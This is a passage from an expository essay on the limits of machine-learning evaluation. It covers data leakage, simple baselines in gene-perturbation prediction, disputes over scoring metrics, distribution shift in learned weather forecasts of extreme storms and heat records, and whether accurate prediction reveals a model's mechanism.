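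The organizers tested the models on answers that were not yet public, so there is good reason to expect similar scores on similar families. The ranking is less secure, because the winning model for grades changed more than half the time when researchers resampled the data to make new test sets. This matters little for the main finding, because all the models did badly.

Some researchers wondered whether the scores show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. This is a predictability inference, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the evidence doesn't support it. The survey recorded 12,942 features but covered only 4,242 families, which may be too few for a complex model to learn from. It also missed things that mattered. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found that one child had done better than predicted because of a strong social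 network outside the immediate family. Some other outcomes are easier to predict, such as hourly wages, for which a study of Americans in their 40s reached a score of 0.53.

The result supports a narrower conclusion, that predictions about individual lives will probably be poor with the data researchers usually have, especially for young people from disadvantaged families. The challenge also gives some evidence that simple models with a few variables can compete with complex ones. Deciding what governments should do would take a further argument. They may abandon programs that could have helped if they wrongly conclude that lives are unpredictable, or direct money using predictions that often fail if they wrongly conclude the opposite.

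### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when a model's training includes information that the model wouldn't have in real use, which inflates its test score. It can happen even if the modeller trains and tests on different cases. Suppose a researcher has 40 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 10,000 random yes–no measurements of each patient. The researcher looks for the measurement that best matches the diagnoses of all 40 patients. Among so many measurements, the best will typically match about 32 of the 40 diagnoses. The researcher then sets aside 20 patients at random as a test set and finds that the measurement is right for about 16, an accuracy of 80%. The measurement would be right for only half of new patients, but the test overstates its accuracy because the researcher chose it before setting the test patients aside.

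*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. The list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts cover only errors that someone looked for and found, so they don't show how common leakage is overall. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

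Leakage is especially hard to rule out for language models, whose training text may include the test questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, and reused data is more likely to be in the training text.

### Simple baselines and gene perturbation

A correct score can also mislead if nobody has checked how well a simple method, called a baseline, would do. Biologists and computer scientists have been arguing since 2025 over how neural networks compare with good baselines on one important task.

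A gene's expression is how active it is in a cell. In a perturbation experiment, biologists turn one or two genes up or down and measure how the expression of thousands of others changes. Testing every gene, let alone every pair, would cost too much, so researchers have built neural networks to predict the results. One network, GEARS, draws on a database of what genes do. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS's predictions for single genes with those of an earlier neural network, a baseline that predicts no change, and a method that passes effects along an inferred network of genes. Other neural networks, such as scGPT and scFoundation, are foundation models, which are large networks trained on general data (here, data from millions of cells) and then adapted to particular tasks.

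Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such networks. In one experiment, they trained the networks on 100 single perturbations and 62 pairs, then asked them to predict another 62 pairs. Their main baseline adds up the two separate effects:

predicted expression = expression with A + expression with B − normal expression

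If a gene's normal level is 5, and perturbing A changes it to 7 and perturbing B changes it to 4, an additive baseline predicts 7 + 4 − 5 = 6 for perturbing both. It uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error. By design, it can't predict interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum of the two separate effects. But the networks were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts no change.

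For single genes absent from training, the baselines were a small linear model and the average response to all perturbations in the training data. No network consistently beat either baseline. The best method was the linear model given data from a separate perturbation experiment, which suggests that relevant data helped more than a complex network.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think that some earlier comparisons were too easy for the neural networks. The linear model in the scGPT study, for example, seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation. To avoid putting the networks at a disadvantage, they asked the networks' developers to check their code. They also filled in some values from the test data so that they could run two of the networks, accepting that this leakage might help those two. Their study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

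### The dispute over how to score the predictions

Critics replied that the baselines did well because of the scores. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues compared 13 scores on 14 datasets. They call a score "well-calibrated" if it clearly separates a very good prediction from an uninformative one, a different sense of the word from calibrated confidence. They found that mean squared error often did poorly by this standard. On scores that met it, neural networks beat the average, the no-change baseline and the linear model, and sometimes even the additive one.

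Squared error can favor a prediction of no change over one that gets every affected gene right. Suppose a perturbation raises the expression of 10 genes by 1 unit each and leaves 990 others unchanged. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10. A network that gets all 10 affected genes right but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has a total of 990 × 0.15², or about 22.

Scoring only the genes that changed would fix this but create another problem. A network that predicted a rise of 1 unit for all 1,000 genes would then look perfect. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) list the lack of negative examples as a drawback of such a score. They also acknowledge that another common score, the correlation between predicted and observed changes, overrates predictions of the average response when many perturbations share effects.

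Larger comparisons in 2026 gave more mixed results. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested over 600 models. They too saw no clear benefit from foundation models on a popular older dataset, but larger datasets revealed consistent differences. The most useful models described each gene using existing biological knowledge, especially about which proteins interact. To predict the effect of a new gene, the team found the genes with the most similar descriptions and averaged their measured responses. In one cell line, the best description closed 77% of the gap between the average-response baseline and the estimated limit set by experimental error. More elaborate methods of predicting from that description did no better.

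Li, You and colleagues (2026) used 25 datasets and 24 scores in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. When they compared expression levels directly, most correlations were above 0.95, and weak perturbations looked easiest to predict because the cells had barely changed. When they compared changes in expression, strong perturbations looked easiest. After further training, the foundation models tended to give predictions close to the dataset's average.

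*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of eight methods on six datasets. The table shows six of the methods, with both scores multiplied by 100. The Large Perturbation Model (LPM) is a neural network from 2025.

| Method | Squared error (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest using known gene functions | 12.68 | 54.77 |
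| Random forest using scFoundation's description of genes | 11.77 | 51.92 |
| Average training response | 12.40 | 48.92 |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model | 14.31 | 47.70 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 |
| LPM | 25.14 | 26.70 |

They ran every method with its default settings, so some might improve with tuning. They also found a fault in a common way of scoring predictions. Many models predict one expression profile for each perturbation, but the scoring program needs many cells, so it copies the profile. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 normal cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. Even the baseline that predicts no change appeared to show significant effects for 69.2% of the gene and perturbation pairs tested. For one score that relies on this test, raising the cutoff from 50 genes to 4,000, or to all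 available genes if there were fewer, changed which method won in 86.7% of evaluations.

New networks still have mixed results. *OCCAM* (2026) introduced one that was better than eight other methods, including four simple baselines, at telling perturbations apart in three cell lines. But in one of those lines, all five neural networks in the comparison had an average error in predicting expression at least ten times the error from simply predicting normal levels. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a trivial linear baseline beat all the neural networks it tested.

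These results don't support a general verdict for or against neural networks. Foundation models can supply useful descriptions of genes, and a simple method can often use them well. Whether a network beats a baseline depends on the score and the cells. On ImageNet, different scores mostly ranked the models alike, which is one of the conditions for extrapolation. Here the scores often disagree, so a biologist has to choose the one that suits the purpose. A laboratory deciding which gene to perturb next may care mostly about telling perturbations apart, but one that needs actual expression levels would have been better off with the baseline in the cell line where OCCAM failed.

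### Do valid inferences chain together?

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two inferences can each be supported by a good study, yet may not support the conclusion someone draws by combining them.

Separate studies can leave part of a system untested. Suppose a language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a program that searches for its own documents. Together, these results don't show that the reviewed drafts will be sound. If the program misses a crucial case in 20% of its searches, neither study would reveal it, because the first didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

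A chain of studies can also fail when the studies do connect. Suppose two programs each draft memos for the same 1,000 requests. The program with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective memos and the other produces 90. Lawyers review all the memos and catch 90 of the 100 defects. If a firm applied that 90% rate to both programs, it would expect 1 defect to remain from the higher-scoring program and 9 from the other. But suppose the higher-scoring program's defects are mostly omitted cases, which are hard to spot, and the lawyers caught only 5 of its 10. They must then have caught 85 of the other program's 90. Both programs are left with 5 defects, so the higher benchmark score made no difference to the final work.

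In symbols, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The firm needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The study of reviewers gives only P(Z | D), which averages over the programs. The firm can safely use it instead if the benchmark score carries no further information about how well review will work once the state of the draft is known. In the example, it does.

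Reynolds sets out seven requirements for joining two studies. The studies must match where they join in the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Their assumptions must be compatible, and the uncertainty of the first must carry over to the second, including any that comes from shared data.

One objection is that these requirements add nothing to Kane's, since Kane already requires an argument to be complete and coherent. Reynolds largely agrees, and presents them as a way to apply Kane's approach when different groups have produced the evidence. Few people would dispute the logical point if it were stated plainly, but it is easy to overlook in practice because a phrase like "legal tasks" can describe two quite different sets of cases. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal search tools as free of invented content because the tools drew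 on trusted databases. Researchers who tested two of the tools found invented content in more than 17% of queries.

The requirements also help clarify what ImageNet scores can support. The evidence for generalization covers both error rates and model rankings, but only the rankings carry over reliably to other benchmarks. A model's ImageNet score can therefore be used to infer how it is likely to rank against other models on another benchmark, but not what its error rate will be there.

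Checking all seven requirements for every join would take a lot of work, and someone would find a problem like the one in the memo example only if they suspected that reviewers do better with some programs than others. Reynolds points out that a direct test can often replace the chain. The law firm can run a sample of its own requests through the program and the usual review, then count the defects in the final memos. This would not show that the benchmark predicts anything, but the firm could judge the program without knowing that.

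## What happens when conditions differ from the training data

A law firm's test results may no longer hold once the firm takes on a new type of case. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Weather forecasting is useful for studying such shifts because scientists can compare neural networks with physics-based models on the same days, including days more extreme than any in the training data.

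### How an average hides the problem

Suppose a model's temperature forecasts have an average error of 2 degrees on ordinary days and 10 degrees on storm days. If storms make up 5% of days, the overall average error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4 degrees. If their share rises to 30%, the average becomes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 degrees. The model is as good as before on each kind of day, but someone who knew only the first average would not expect the second.

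A forecaster who knows that storms will become more common can correct the estimate by giving each test case a weight:

expected error in use ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

Here ℓ is the error on one case, p(x) is how common the conditions x were in the test data, and q(x) is how common they will be in use. A storm day gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and an ordinary day 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. With 100 test days, the five storm days contribute 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 and the others contribute 140, so the estimate is 440/100 = 4.4.

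Reweighting assumes that the same conditions still lead to the same outcomes. It also needs test cases for all the conditions that will occur in use. If hurricanes reach a region for the first time, p(x) is zero for hurricanes, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no past errors to weight. Even when storms are only rare, the estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on a few cases. In the example, five days supply more than two-thirds of the total.

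### Robust to what?

According to a summary by Grote and colleagues, Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote define something as robust if it stays stable when something else, called the modifier, changes. Users of this definition have to specify which changes count and how much instability is acceptable, whereas people often call a model robust without saying what it can withstand. For example, a river model might be robust in the sense that its average error rises by no more than 10% when yearly rainfall falls by up to a quarter. The same model could fail if rainfall halved.

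The account separates several problems that can all make a model fail after it passed its tests:

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | Background conditions change | COVID-19 mutated, and some early symptoms stopped being useful for diagnosis |
| Performativity | Using the model changes what it predicts | An epidemic forecast leads a government to impose a lockdown |
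| Shortcut learning | The model relies on a clue that does not hold elsewhere | A network diagnoses skin cancer from doctors' ink marks |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters the input to cause an error | Tiny changes to a photograph change its label |

Different kinds of change call for different remedies. Reweighting the training data can help if a known type of storm becomes more common, but it would not have helped with COVID-19, because the link between symptoms and disease had changed. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which is called performativity, so even a good forecast can look wrong afterwards. If a forecast of many deaths leads to a lockdown that prevents them, we cannot tell from the death count alone whether the model was right.

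Freiesleben and Grote's definition is causal because it concerns what would happen if someone changed the modifier. Scientists can't make a hurricane stronger to test a forecast, but they can change which hurricanes a network is trained on.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates its future state from equations of motion. Simplified formulas called parametrisations approximate processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere a few hours ahead and uses that prediction as input for the next step. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

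Learned weather models now do better than physics-based ones on most standard scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the learned model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 targets. These scores average over the whole globe and all available days, so rare storms have little effect on them.

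Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They trained a learned model called FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full data;
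- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5;
- the data without a random quarter, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies on each version, from different starting weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The pressure in every cyclone fell below 970 hectopascals, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

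The networks trained on data that included strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. Those trained without any strong cyclones failed, and their forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the predicted storm weakened when it should have intensified. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 kilometres an hour in a day, these networks predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated an error.

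The usual scores would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths. Having less training data did not cause the problem, since randomly removing a quarter of the data did no harm as long as the strong cyclones stayed in.

The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained storms at higher latitudes with equally low pressure, but these did not help the networks. Those storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help: for three of 13 western Pacific storms, networks trained with strong cyclones only from elsewhere did about as well as those trained on the full data. A network may therefore cope with an event that is new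 to a region if its training data include similar events produced by the same process in another.

Sun and colleagues note that giving rare storms more weight in training cannot help with storms that never appear in the training data. They tested only one network, an early model that needed little enough computing power to train 25 times, but they expect other models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way.

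### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Retraining is too expensive for testing many models, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for real events that went beyond the training data. For every land location outside Antarctica and every month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records set in 2020. One heat wave can break records at many neighbouring places, so the records are far from independent.

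Over all days, two of the three main learned models predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. For record-breaking events, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near that record. With a hard ceiling at 40 degrees, a forecast would be 1 degree too low on a day of 41 degrees and 4 degrees too low on a day of 44.

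Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a systematic problem with extrapolation. But part of the bias must have another source, because *Turning Up the Heat* (2025) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated temperatures during heat waves even in years included in their training data.

One explanation is that these models are trained to minimize squared error, or something close to it, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, and the record is 38. Predicting 35 gives an expected squared error of 25, while predicting either 30 or 40 gives 50. Even a network that had learned the odds perfectly would therefore predict 35 and miss a possible record. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 40 about half the time.

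### The dispute over false alarms

Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days creates a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A model that predicted a record every day would never miss one, and its false alarms would go uncounted. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that accounted for false alarms, and HRES still did better.

Zhang then joined a team that compared several scores on the same forecasts for 2022, from HRES and three learned models (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*). The table converts the paper's rates for heat records into rounded numbers per 100 records that occurred.

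| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records but also raised the most false alarms. It generally won when the team scored only the days with records, but at longer lead times it lost badly on a score that also counts false alarms. That score is not neutral either, because it penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. When the team separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, they found that all four models carried roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in how often they predicted them.

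A user can choose between them by comparing the cost of protection with the loss from an event they hadn't prepared for. Messori and colleagues describe a study that made this comparison for temperature and wind forecasts from HRES and ECMWF's own learned model. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the possible loss, and the learned model was more valuable where protection was expensive. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might accept two false alarms for each correct warning, but a factory that has to shut down for a day might not.

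### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Many forecasting centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and use its spread to estimate probabilities. Newer learned models produce ensembles too, which avoids comparing an average with a single possible outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these models, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

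The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a heat record and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it was not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier.

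This result reverses the verdict on heat records, but it depends on which dataset defines a record. Wessel and colleagues took the observed temperatures from ECMWF's operational analyses, the estimates of current weather from which its forecasts start. Those analyses contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When judged against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The learned models did better again when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but they still missed about half of the station records entirely.

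The study covered one year and one variable, and its authors say it does not rule out problems with extrapolation. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville, so a network could have learned from other places what such heat looks like. That would fit what Sun and colleagues found for cyclones in different oceans. Heat more extreme than any in the training data, at any location, would be a harder test.

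Cyclones remain difficult for the new models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location of about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may partly explain this, because ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds. Further training on ECMWF's operational analyses did not remove the bias.

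Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons, not including the October results from Wessel's team. Learned models mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, and the evidence on extreme rainfall was mixed. Physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of events. They also did better on record-breaking events, though the evidence for this was narrower. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from hybrids, which use machine learning to correct a physics-based forecast or couple the two kinds of model.

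The hybrid model NeuralGCM, for example, solves equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and adds occasional neural-network corrections for processes the equations leave out. Its equations still apply in an unprecedented storm, but the learned corrections may not. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming, without tests, that hybrids will handle gray swans. The gap has closed for probabilities of record heat, at least by some standards, but not for the peak winds of cyclones.

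### No learning without assumptions

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience logically guarantees that the future will resemble it. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, state a version of this problem statistically. For example, a forecaster might have to predict whether each of three storms, all unlike any on record, will intensify. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely, any forecaster gets 1.5 answers right on average, whether the answers come from a neural network, a physics-based model or a coin. Wolpert showed more generally that all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data when performance is averaged over every possible relation between inputs and outputs.

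Some methods can still work better than others in practice. Treating every possible relation as equally likely already assumes that the past carries no information about new cases. In 2021, Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald gave a more constructive reply, arguing that many standard learning methods are not meant to work from data alone. Such a method also needs a model class, the set of functions it can choose from, and its guarantee is relative to that class. Given enough data, the method will probably do nearly as well as the best function in the class, but even that function may be poor.

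The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the class of models is. Grote and colleagues compare straight lines with polynomials of degree five, curves whose formula includes powers up to x⁵. Moving one data point hardly changes the best-fitting line but can greatly change the best-fitting polynomial, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the polynomial. Deep neural networks often come from classes with no limit on their flexibility, for which the theory gives no useful guarantee, so scientists have to rely on data held out from training.

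Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply helps explain how a network can learn to forecast ordinary weather, but the guarantee, like a held-out test, does not cover unprecedented storms. Trusting a forecast of such a storm requires a reason to think that a function that fits the observed range will also fit beyond it.

If a model class for a tank with two holes, one above the other, contains only functions of the form outflow = k × storage, a single measurement fixes k and gives a prediction for every possible storage. The extrapolation comes almost entirely from the choice of class. It fails once the water rises above the upper hole, because no function in the class describes outflow through both holes.

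### Why equations sometimes extrapolate better

Zhang and colleagues think that HRES does better on records because physical principles hold beyond the range of past weather, while the learned models mostly interpolate between past patterns. Their explanation is plausible for the equations of motion, which physicists have tested in many other settings. But these equations are only part of a weather model. Messori and colleagues point out that parametrisations that work in most conditions may do worse in extremes, and that the processes behind an extreme may differ from those behind average weather.

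The London forecast shows that a model built on well-tested physics can still fail just outside its usual range. Wessel and colleagues also tried a simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. With the correction, between 9% and 16% of heat records were hotter than every forecast, down from about 40%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. The size of this improvement suggests that many of the misses came from systematic errors in near-ground temperature and from too little spread among the forecasts, which a statistical formula could partly correct.

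Another possible explanation is that equations enforce physical constraints, such as the conservation of energy, and that neural networks usually do not. Sun and colleagues checked a related constraint, the balance of forces in a cyclone:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side adds the centrifugal force to the effect of the Earth's rotation on a wind of speed V, where f measures that rotation. ERA5's cyclones satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. A lack of balance therefore can't explain why one set of networks did so much better than the other. Enforcing the balance might still improve both.

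A model can also satisfy constraints of this kind and still predict badly. The one-hole model of the tank conserves water, since every millimetre that leaves the store appears as outflow, but it fails when the water is high. CaRT+ also keeps a strict water balance, yet in dry Australian years it overestimated the flow by more than the neural network did.

The evidence suggests that equations extrapolate well when the processes they describe remain the important ones. The early ozone models failed over Antarctica because they left out reactions that had seemed unimportant. Scientists can look for such gaps before a forecast fails, because they can list the processes in an equation-based model and test them separately. It is harder to find out whether a network's training data contained a sufficiently similar process. High-latitude storms with the same air pressure as tropical cyclones seemed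 relevant to forecasting them, and researchers could tell that these storms did not help only by retraining the network.

Scientists cannot test learned models directly against a future climate, so they have used physics-based models as a stand-in for the truth. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested several learned models this way on the storm behind the 2017 Oroville Dam crisis in California, giving them the conditions of a warmer climate. Two of them lost almost the entire effect of the warming within 24 hours, as judged by the physics-based simulation. Such a test can show where a network departs from the physical equations, but not whether those equations are wrong.

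Physics-based models can also supply storms that the historical record lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data, and cite evidence that FourCastNet forecasts cyclones better when its training data include such storms. *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) uses NeuralGCM to look for small changes in observed starting conditions that would turn an ordinary cyclone into one like Hurricane Sandy. A network trained on simulated storms would not have to extrapolate to storms that strong, but its forecasts would depend on whether the simulated storms were realistic.

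## Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has the right mechanism

Accurate storm forecasts don't establish that a neural network has learned how storms work. If it had, its forecast of an unprecedented storm would be easier to trust. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but the ellipses did not explain why planets move that way. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation later explained the ellipses and also apply to tides and cannonballs. A neural network that predicts well might have found something like Newton's laws, something like Kepler's ellipses, or only a collection of shortcuts.

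### Two kinds of ignorance about a network

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe its result. A process can therefore become less opaque as people learn more about it. Equation-based models can be opaque too, since even the head of the group behind CovidSim did not know how many parameters it had.

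*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three things a user might know: the algorithm, how programmers turned it into code, and how that code ran on particular hardware and data. The team that examined CovidSim lacked the third when the original code gave different numbers on different computers.

Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. Someone could follow every change to the weights during training and still not know which features of the data the finished network relies on. Physicists can also investigate what a network has learned without looking at its weights, by removing the information about one quantity, such as a particle's mass, from the data and measuring how much worse the network does. Boge thinks not knowing what a model has learned is a special problem for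 neural networks, because people who write a simulation begin with assumptions about the target system.

### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the real process, limits what scientists can understand from the model more than its opacity does. Many people assume instead that scientists can't use a model to understand the world unless they understand the model.

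Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's simple model of segregation. Two kinds of coins, representing people of two races, occupy squares on a board. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. With eight neighbours, a coin moves if only two are like it (75% differ) but stays if three are (62.5% differ). After enough moves the board becomes segregated, although no coin needs a majority of similar neighbours.

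Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregation, which identifies something that could produce it, rather than a how-actually explanation, which identifies what does. The model could not explain segregation in any real city until researchers found evidence, though limited, that people's preferences affect where they move. Knowing whether someone ran the model on a computer or a checkerboard would not have helped explain a real city's segregation.

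Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so link uncertainty is higher.
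- A third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs of each person, it could tell which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Link uncertainty is very high.

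The three networks differ in how much they help scientists understand, and Sullivan concludes that opacity can't account for the difference.

### Objections to Sullivan

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters but deny that opacity is harmless. Sullivan argues that a climate scientist doesn't need to know how a computer calculates factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist knows what a factorial is, so the method of calculation doesn't matter. But nobody has a comparable description of the function a network computes. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible inputs, too many to check one by one.

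They also argue that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate. The skin-cancer network, for example, relied on doctors' ink marks, but medical knowledge about moles supports a network's diagnosis only if the network responds to the mole. A scientist can't tell which link needs evidence without knowing something about what the network uses.

Whether Sullivan is right also depends on what counts as understanding. Räz and Beisbart agree that an opaque network can suggest ideas to investigate and provide objectual understanding, a grasp of the connections within a subject. Explanatory understanding, or understanding why something happens, requires more. They doubt that Deep Patient offers even a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows that illness can be predicted from records, but not how an illness might develop.

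Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also thinks that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain. Jensen argues that the real obstacle is mechanism uncertainty, which means that scientists may not know the causes behind a dependency even when a network has captured one that exists in the world. On this view, networks resemble phenomenological models, such as Kepler's ellipses, which describe a regularity without explaining it.

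Sullivan's comparison shows that equally opaque models can differ in what they teach us. Opacity may still matter, since all three networks were opaque and making any of them more transparent might have helped. Sullivan has since argued, in *Do ML models represent their targets?* (2024), that a network can be useful to science without resembling its target, much as a highly simplified toy model can.

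### The orbit experiment

Researchers often can't check whether a network has found the right mechanism for a real disease, because they don't know the mechanism themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by using planetary orbits, where the laws are known.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws, leaving out the small pull of the planets on one another. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, a type of neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from earlier ones. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network chose a bin instead of calculating a number. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² has the same formula as the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, so 1 is perfect.

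Vafa and colleagues next tested whether the network could use Newton's laws for a related task. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable form should have needed only a few examples. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

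The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise the forces it predicted. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance, although under Newton's law doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

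The strange formulas are good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to this task. They are weaker evidence that it applied five other laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule.

### The inductive bias probe

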